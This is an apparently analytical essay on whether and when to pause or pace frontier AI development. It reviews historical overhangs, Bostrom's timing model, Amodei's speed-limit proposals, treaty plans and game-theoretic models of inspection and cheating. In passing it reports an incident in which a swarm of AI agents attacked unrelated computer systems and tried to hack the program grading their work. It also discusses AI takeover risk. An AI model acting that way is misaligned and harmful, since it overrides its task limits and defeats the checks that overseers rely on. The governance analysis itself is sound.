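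Optical fibre has the clearest graph of a pause followed by a jump. Cable capacity rose steadily, paused, then shot up to rejoin its trend, for technical reasons. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators went through similar phases, as each design approached its limits and physicists replaced it with a better one. These cases show that a field can get stuck and then leap forward, which may well happen in AI, but they don't show what happens when a law holds a field back.

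Alcohol looked like a promising test case because the United States banned it in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. American industry improved a great deal in those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which is weak evidence against a sudden collapse in price, since taxes and habits also affect drinking.

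Nobody has lifted the restrictions on nuclear power, so the evidence here is what people predict would happen if they were lifted. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules helped reverse the trend. People who want looser rules say that construction costs could fall tenfold, to their 1960s level. If they thought achievable costs had kept falling despite the restrictions, they would extend the trend of 1963 to 1966 to the present and predict a millionfold fall. Heninger argues that nobody predicts this. But a four-year trend is a poor guide to sixty years, and the price of steel and concrete alone rules out such a fall. One reader also argued that nuclear power does have an overhang, because better reactor designs exist that hardly anyone has built. On this view, there would be some catch-up, but only after the industry had spent years replacing its lost workers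 and factories.

### The navies between the wars

Another reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the main naval powers' battleships. During the treaty years, engineers kept improving aircraft and learning to fly them from ships. The limits lapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, the US Navy went from the equivalent of about 7 large aircraft carriers at the start of its war to about 61 in 1945. The fleet's total tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The reader argued that Japan had planned for the fleet it could see and then faced one several times larger.

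Heninger looked up tonnage figures for many countries and at first found something like an overhang for the United States, perhaps one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded Heninger that the figures were unusable because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

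Better figures might not have settled much, because the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without a treaty. The size of a navy mostly reflects how threatened a country feels and how much it decides to spend. Still, a crisis may end a restraint and then push spending far above the old trend. Neither of Stein-Perlman's models covers that. Developers could overshoot the hidden curve if the end of a pause coincided with a war or an arms race.

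### What a search like this can tell us

To judge an AI pause, one needs to know how often a jump follows when an outside halt ends cleanly and the inputs have kept improving. Very few of the several hundred graphs include a halt like that. If only three did, and each had an even chance of leading to a jump, there would still be a one in eight chance of finding no jumps. The search is good evidence that overhangs are rare in the history of technology, but they are rare partly because clean pauses are rare.

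The size of the jump also depends on whether the input keeps improving during the ban. Jet engines improved regardless of what happened to racing cars, because racing teams bought almost none of them. But AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so Heninger expects a ban on AI to slow hardware progress too. This supports the case for a small jump if the ban covers most uses of AI, but if people could keep using existing models, much of the demand for chips would remain.

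A comment on Heninger's post points out a more basic difference: progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a halt, while progress in AI might be limited by compute, which can keep getting cheaper while leading developers wait. Also, none of the technologies in the search could do research. A better car helps far less in designing the next car than a better AI model can help in building the next model. So the historical record has no example of a technology that resumed after a halt with thousands of copies of itself working on its improvement.

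Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible and would be bad, but should not be the default expectation. If a ban ended at all, AI would more likely progress afterward at about its old rate or more slowly. This conclusion seems reasonable for a long and broad ban, but less convincing for a brief cap on training in 2026, which would leave most of the money, people and chips in place.

### The freeze on television stations

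A case that Heninger does not discuss comes closer to what critics of a pause fear. In September 1948 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences for new television stations because it had placed stations in neighbouring areas too close together and their signals interfered. Officials meant the freeze to last only a few months, according to Time magazine, but it lasted until April 1952 (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007, *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*). That fits Heninger's view that temporary bans get extended, but the freeze then ended fairly cleanly. The country had 108 stations, and the new plan made room for 2,053.

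The trade newsletter Television Digest had expected the FCC to authorise 25 to 50 new stations by the end of 1952, but the FCC authorised 175 (Television Digest, 1953). In its first twelve months of processing applications, the FCC approved 398 stations and had about 600 more applications waiting, according to its *19th annual report* (1954). Television Digest (1954) recorded 346 approvals in calendar year 1953. The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* shows how these approvals translated into stations on the air.

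| Year | Stations on the air on 1 January | Families with a television |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 108 | 15.3 million |
| 1953 | 125 | 20.4 million |
| 1954 | 349 | 26.0 million |
| 1955 | 411 | 30.7 million |
| 1956 | 442 | 34.9 million |

The number of stations almost tripled in 1953, then grew by 18 percent in 1954 and 8 percent in 1955. Approvals had already fallen sharply by then. The *Yearbook of radio and television* (1955) gives a net gain of just over 100 authorisations in the year to June 1954, down from nearly 400 the year before.

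Whether this was full catch-up depends on how licensing would have gone without the freeze. The FCC issued a little over 100 licences between 1946 and the start of the freeze, according to *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006). At that average pace, the country would have had roughly 300 stations by the start of 1954, so the actual total of 349 was on or slightly above the earlier trend. If licensing would have sped up without the freeze, as seems likely for a new and popular industry, catch-up was only partial.

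The timing partly supports both sides. The freeze lasted 43 months, and most of the rush was over about 20 months after it ended. New stations had to apply, often compete with other applicants, and then build, so only 17 were on the air by the end of 1952. These sequential steps spread the jump over more than a year but did not prevent it. Money and talent had also stayed in the industry, perhaps because everyone expected the freeze to end and the existing stations were still broadcasting to a growing audience.

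Television had also been halted earlier, when the government banned the construction of new stations to save materials for the war, less than a year after commercial broadcasting began in July 1941. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) describes what built up during the ban: better cameras, a way to broadcast cinema films, factories ready to switch from military electronics to television sets, and families with savings to spend. Television grew very fast after 1945, but it had barely started before the war, so there is no earlier trend to measure the catch-up against.

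The number of stations measures how far television had spread, not how good it was. The freeze delayed the spread of a technology that already worked, so it was more like keeping finished AI models from the public than like stopping research on stronger ones. It also held back only one of the things television needed, since families still had to buy sets. The number of families that owned one rose by between four and six million every year from 1952 to 1956, without a leap like the one in stations. Ownership in the places that had waited longest for a station had largely caught up by 1960, as Gentzkow and Shapiro found, but the catch-up was gradual.

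## The case for saving restraint for the late stage

People who want to save restraint for the late stage mainly argue that a month of delay improves safety more when researchers have nearly human-level AI to study than when they have only much weaker models. A government or company that can delay for only a limited number of months should therefore save them for the end. This argument does not depend on how large a jump would follow an early pause.

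### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon but may die in the meantime. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

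*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

That version only allows a choice between launching now and never launching. If the launch can be delayed while safety work lowers the risk, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. A short delay is enough when the risk falls very fast, and waiting gains little when it barely falls. The best delay is longest at rates in between, but even then it is usually under ten years.

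A rough calculation shows why the stage matters. Someone with a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year can expect to live another forty years. If a launch today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it cut that risk by more than about two percentage points (2.5 percent of the 80 percent chance of success). Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers can cut the risk by one point a year while they have only weaker models, and by one point a month once they have the real system. Delay before the system exists then does more harm than good, while a pause afterwards is worthwhile until progress slows to about two points a year. Bostrom sums up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and finds it for many settings of the model.

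The pattern depends on Bostrom's assumption that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers can test the system itself and use it in that work.

Bostrom's model favors hurrying in the first phase because it takes a person-affecting moral view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so every delay means deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. From an impersonal point of view, which also counts future generations, Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

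Lock-in mostly harms people who haven't been born yet, so it matters a great deal whether we count them. Anyone who does no longer has Bostrom's reason to hurry, though they could still want to hurry for other reasons, such as fear of an overhang. Counting future people also strengthens the case for a slow second phase, because the losses from waiting are smaller relative to what is at stake.

### What changed Amodei's mind

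In the September essay, Amodei asks what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. Studying their alignment, meaning how well an AI's aims match its developers' intentions, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 an almost endless gold mine by comparison, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

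The comparison with bacteria is fair for alignment research, but not for all the other work people could have done with the time. Training auditors, writing laws and working out how to verify what a data centre is doing did not require stronger models.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more of the work of building the next generation. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei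 worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also pace frontier AI development and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of models.

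Recursive self-improvement ranges from a model writing code to filter training data, which has been routine for years, to a model building its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human understanding the process. Amodei wants to separate the two with a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

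Such a rule has more effect the faster AI is improving, because a company doing its research with a three-month-old model is then further behind what it could be using. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. About one and a half to three months of the delay would therefore fall between those milestones, late in the decisive period. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that a good part of the delay would come when supporters of late restraint want it.

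Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, however, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, creating a small algorithmic overhang inside the company that the January run will benefit from.

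Anthropic has made some use of the time. According to The Straits Times, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that over 100 technical staff are also moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. This supports the view that developers can use time well at the late stage. However, Anthropic could have moved the staff without postponing anything, and fixing security problems does not ensure that a model is well aligned.

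The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the only safe response is to stop the car. Häggström first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after the November essay. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of self-improvement and the dangerous levels, so six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks.

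Much of this dispute is about how much time safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees with what he takes to be Amodei's view, that excellent execution and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If a few months are enough, the United States could probably pause alone near the end. If safety takes years, a late American pause would be too short, since the AI Futures Project expects China to catch up about a year after an American halt. Some people are less worried about China. Parrack (2026), for example, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one.

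### Rules that add time early and rules that add it late

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several rules the US government could impose on AI companies. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The project regards this as a stopgap. Under a longer-lasting version, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

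The companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Otherwise, auditors would have to separate safety research from capability research, and most research projects mix the two. A company that did capability research on the published share would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress.

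Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious proposal would bar a company from running more than, for example, a 1 percent existential risk in any month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

These rules add time at different stages. A fixed share of compute slows research throughout, so it adds the most months where progress would have taken the longest. Suppose the first half of the decisive period would take twelve months and the second half six. A rule that halves the speed of progress adds twelve months to the first half and only six to the second. The project thinks more of the added time should come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and researchers have smarter AI to help them. The nine-month rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability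 than at high ones, but the project thinks it still adds too much of its time early. In theory, a risk ceiling would do best, because companies could move quickly while the danger was low and would have to slow down as it grew.

The project illustrates the ceiling with a full-speed takeoff that lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It estimates that a ceiling could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it puts the average risk at roughly 1 percent per company per month. At exactly 1 percent, the total reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total of about 60 percent, so the assessors would have to lower the ceiling as the period got longer to keep the total from rising. The project calls 1 percent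 enormously high, and American regulators allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

A bigger difficulty is that the ceiling only works if someone can measure the risk. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and developers could carry on as before with official backing. Regulators are therefore least able to apply the rule that would time the delay best.

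By November the project was promoting a cruder measure that regulators could start sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent, so the cap would cut this research by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap, which slows progress immediately, with a rule against using the newest models for research, which slows it more in the long run.

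Caps like these do not avoid the overhang problem. If a rule limits a company to using 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research, and it would otherwise use half, the company could increase that compute tenfold soon after the rule ended by reassigning chips that had been serving customers.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) raises the possibility that most of the benefit comes from safety research and little from delay. In this economic model, a company can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, and more heavily at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without postponing any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. The exact figures depend on assumptions about safety work that nobody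 can calibrate well. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work does little harm, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. If that is right, there is little reason to hold back the safety share until the late stage, even if one saves the slowdown for then.

### Knowing when the late stage has begun

In August the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder, a milestone that members of its team expected between 2027 and 2030, on their median estimates. Pacing before then would mostly delay that milestone and would lengthen the takeoff by less. Early pacing is therefore a poor use of scarce delay if nearly all the risk comes after the Automated Coder, but a reasonable one if governments mainly need time to prepare. Some of the team thought starting pacing immediately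 would clearly be good, and others thought it neutral or only weakly good.

By 10 November, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, was calling on behalf of the project for companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives July 2027 as the project's median date for the end of the decisive period. ronbodkin's own model gives February 2029 under a more pessimistic assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge which research results have real value. If the July date is right, the decisive period has started or is about to start, so people who want to wait for the late stage should now agree with those who want to start immediately.

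The date is uncertain, however, and the Automated Coder will be hard to recognise. The project defines it as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company is likely to test this, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from what companies disclose. By the time people agree that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, and a government that had planned to act might have changed its mind.

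Westover compares late restraint to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, in case the brakes work less well than expected. Other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that makes the sacrifice of slowing down now shows that it is serious. A pause that begins near the end with little warning may also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

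These objections are strongest against a plan that is only a promise. A law that set the trigger in advance and gave auditors access to the companies would be more credible, but the trigger would still have to be measurable, and the law would have to stay in force until the trigger was met.

### Practice and public patience

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared a good way to do it. Leicht doubts that a plan to allow a little self-improvement and then start "pacing at just the right time" will reassure many of them. If nobody offers them something better, they will shut down a company or two, ban new models or order all compute into serving customers. The AI Futures Project would accept the last of these as a short-term stopgap, but Leicht fears governments will adopt it because they have no other plan.

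Leicht opposes a full pause and regards halting AI and then resuming from a worse position as a blunder. Leicht recommends preparing three measures and combining them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Leicht also warns that if AI moves too fast for governments, they may respond with something close to nationalisation, with security officials overseeing who may build and use AI. An emergency measure like that could itself lead to lock-in, which is a reason to start with moderate restraint before an emergency.

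Practicing restraint early need not take much time. The AI Futures Project suggests trying out a safety share of 5 to 20 percent, which would set a precedent and teach auditors how to check it. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every computing job, classify it and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Companies could start these disclosures without slowing down, and nearly every form of late restraint would need them.

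An early pause is harder to defend if it requires the public to give up a lot. Bostrom worries that people will refuse a second pause if the first one seems pointless, and this worry is especially relevant here because late restraint would probably require the public to forgo more benefits. Events since 2023 don't settle whether he is right. More than a thousand AI employees asked for pacing tools in 2026 despite the failed call for a pause in 2023, but developers never paused in 2023, so the public never had to give up benefits for a pause that achieved nothing visible.

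Katja Grace (2026) thinks that people worry far too much about overdoing restraint, as she writes in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She argues that stopping too much would do tiny harm compared with failing to stop dangerous AI, and that a society that had stopped would be unlikely to forget about such a useful technology forever. This is a good answer to people who fear a permanent pause, but a less convincing one to Bostrom, because a public that had lost patience with restraint might allow too little of it when the danger was greatest.

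## The case for holding back every input and planning the exit

People who make the overhang argument mostly treat two of its premises as politically unavoidable: that some input keeps improving during a restraint, and that developers can use it quickly afterwards. Others attribute both, and any jump that follows a pause, to poor design. If a restraint covers chips and methods as well as training runs, little accumulates, and if governments agree beforehand how development will resume, developers can't use whatever did accumulate all at once.

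Two detailed proposals try to build a better one. They hold back different inputs, and neither holds back all of them.

### Plan S: stopping large training runs and research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt in progress toward superintelligence. The halt could last decades. The researchers doubt that developers will learn to align a superintelligence before they build one. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, calls this kind of shutdown Plan S.

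The treaty divides training runs by the number of calculations they use. Anyone may do a run below 10^22. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and the treaty prohibits anything larger. This limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Companies could keep serving the models they already have but couldn't train comparable ones.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 useful calculations per second per chip, a cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the ceiling.

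A limit on training wouldn't be effective for long by itself, because better methods achieve more with the same amount of computation. If methods become three times more efficient each year, then after five years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger using the original methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards more capable general AI, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors would have fairly few people to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. It suggests that they might also prohibit work on decentralised training, which could help developers hide a large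 run by spreading it over many small clusters.

The draft also describes what might justify lifting the halt. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and general agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the development. The monitored project matters most for an overhang, because if AI development resumes inside one supervised project, ending the halt doesn't start a race among a dozen companies. But the conditions include no date or test, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether anyone had met them.

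The treaty leaves a gap because it tracks new chips but doesn't stop factories from making them. A hardware overhang could therefore grow for decades inside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a breakout dangerously quick if one party resumed development, secretly or openly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the offending project.

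### Plan A: letting the chips grow

*AI 2040* instead recommends what the AI Futures Project calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI keeps improving under the agreement until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. Both countries then pause until 2040. So the decisive period falls mostly inside the agreement, and the pause comes at its end.

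Until the pause, AI is supposed to improve mainly because developers have more compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that broadly sympathises with the plan, puts the start of the hold on software at about 2030. Companies may research new methods but must publish them, and a consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The main reason to favour more chips over new methods is safety, because a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to oversee than a smaller one that reasons in a code nobody can follow.

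This deliberately builds up both kinds of overhang. Forethought calculates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a weaker effect, in which research speeds up with the square root of compute. Even then, 10,000 times the compute would shorten a year to less than four days, too little time for a parliament to do much. Nobody has evidence for either rule on that scale.

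The AI Futures Project's August proposals for American regulation say it put "mutually assured compute destruction" into Plan A because of the risk of a very fast takeoff after a collapse. Under the plan, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country detected that the other had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

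Chip factories and robots have to be in exposed zones too, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild its data centres. Each country also keeps some compute in cold storage, out of its rival's reach, in about the same proportions as before the deal. If the deal collapses, the countries should then return to roughly where they started, instead of releasing ten years of growth at once.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

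Forethought doubts the arrangement would work when needed. Inspectors would have to notice a breach within hours or days, because a secret intelligence explosion might be over in a week. The cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before the missiles arrived, or land troops to defend its data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some data centres near China and some near the United States, neither country could destroy all of Europe's compute without trusting the other to help.

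Forethought worries most about the decision itself. The peace depends on a country being willing to strike, but the fear of retaliation that prevents strikes under nuclear deterrence would discourage this one too. By 2040 the chips, factories and robots at stake would make up most of the physical economy. China would also lose ground by striking, because its compute would fall from more than half that of the United States under the deal to only about a tenth if both were left with their cold storage. A government that was unsure whether the danger justified striking might deliberate for a few days, which could be too long.

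One fix Forethought suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Letting AI launch attacks on its own is also hard to reconcile with worrying about losing control of it.

Forethought leans towards holding back compute first. Governments would ban new chip factories and more compute, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. That leaves far less pent-up progress to release if the deal fails. However, secret projects can steal methods more easily than chip factories, and stronger methods may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. But a government that limits chips first can build more later if the plan goes badly, while chips are very hard to get rid of once they're built. I think limiting chips first is better for anyone mainly worried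 about an overhang, though it may be worse for alignment.

Neither order settles who decides when to restart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make all compute visible and vulnerable but contains no actual decision procedures. An exit plan includes a restart date, but in 2040 one government may want to proceed while the other wants five more years.

### What governments lose by waiting

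Both plans depend on governments still being able to find the chips and limit their use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could remove this ability and judges how easily governments could undo each one. Four look reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspectors. The spread of chips to untracked owners would be difficult to reverse. Progress in methods would be almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't be made to forget what they have learned.

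The two trends make each other worse. Better methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs, so inspectors have to watch smaller clusters while more chips go undetected. Distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model, makes even small clusters a concern.

Barnett also worries that somebody will train a dangerous model before the restraint begins. Inspectors would then have to watch even clusters too small for training, because running a model takes so few chips. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about one terabyte for the top open models, and no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a model that can automate AI research exists, governments would therefore have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty they drafted in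 2025 would then need more invasive controls. In late 2026, models already do much of the work of AI research, so the treaty's relatively light controls may no longer be enough.

No one can say in advance where the points of no return lie, so Barnett recommends acting early. But the recommended actions are mostly preparation: tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, and talking to China. People who want to save restraint for the late stage need these just as much. *The Closing Window* is therefore a much better argument for early preparation than for an early pause. It also counts against an early pause that caps training but leaves research free, because better methods can gradually make the cap less effective.

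### A leader that stops alone

If no agreement is possible, a leading country can stop only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that catching up would take about a year. Some of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and there would be less to copy once the Americans stopped.

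*Agreements Have a Clock* works out how much difference this makes. Each month the follower closes part of the gap by its own research and a fixed share of what remains by copying. If both worked at steady rates, then after the leader stops

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ*

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is progress from copying divided by progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The more the follower depends on copying, the longer the last stretch takes. In the main version of the model, where research also speeds up over time, a six-month lead lasts 12 months if copying supplied 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. With no copying it lasts six. Nobody measured the 81 percent, however. Li Gan, the economist who wrote the study, inferred it from the AI Futures Project's own estimates, so it can't confirm them.

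Gan's simulations put the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race, and at 29 percent if the leader stops for 12 months to do safety research. The lower figure assumes that the first country to reach top-expert AI somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme runs to completion, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The domestic risk ceiling favoured by supporters of late restraint raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing, because it slows the leader just as both countries reach the most dangerous levels.

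A leader can extend its lead by making itself harder to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which methods leak to the follower lengthens the 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens them to 13.3. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies race with poor security, China may steal their strongest models soon after the companies build them, so going slower while improving security could leave the United States further ahead.

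### How an agreement runs out of time

In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause of 12 months does little better than a unilateral one, leaving a 27 percent risk. The benefit of an agreement is that a country can pause for longer. A mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. Both countries must keep to the agreement throughout, which gets harder over time even if neither cheats.

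At the start of Gan's pause, the leader has just reached the Automated Coder and the follower is six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The visible gap between the two countries doesn't change. But a follower that starts cheating in month 24 can do research four times as fast as it could have on the first day, and needs less than half as long to catch up with the paused leader.

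Whether it would cheat depends on what it stands to gain. Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race at 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. With *p* as the chance that they catch it in time, cheating is no better than complying when

*3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5*

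so inspectors need about a 32 percent chance of success. They have to succeed before the follower catches up. As that time gets shorter, inspectors must work faster and monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the cost reaches 1.5 when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

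| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather have a race, worth 1.0, than accept the burden of deterring cheating. A fixed inspection standard can fail even sooner. A promise to detect cheating within ten months is good enough on the first day, but by month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

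Several changes would affect how long the agreement can last. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, restraint becomes safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the price of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and a follower that cheated from then on could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. If the price doubles, the agreement never starts. The agreement can last only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

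### Which numbers to believe

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The values Gan puts on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is also illustrative. In the model, inspectors always have 12 months to catch a cheating leader. If that time shrinks as compute grows, and a year's progress at full speed is enough for a decisive lead, the agreement fails at month 12.4.

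The most important assumption may be that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. If what matters is getting there first, the follower gains little by breaking out, and the clock is much less worrying.

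Other features of the model are too reassuring. Deterrence only means that cheating brings no net gain on average. A follower that cheated at the 32 percent threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 percent, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would ever agree to buy, even on the first day.

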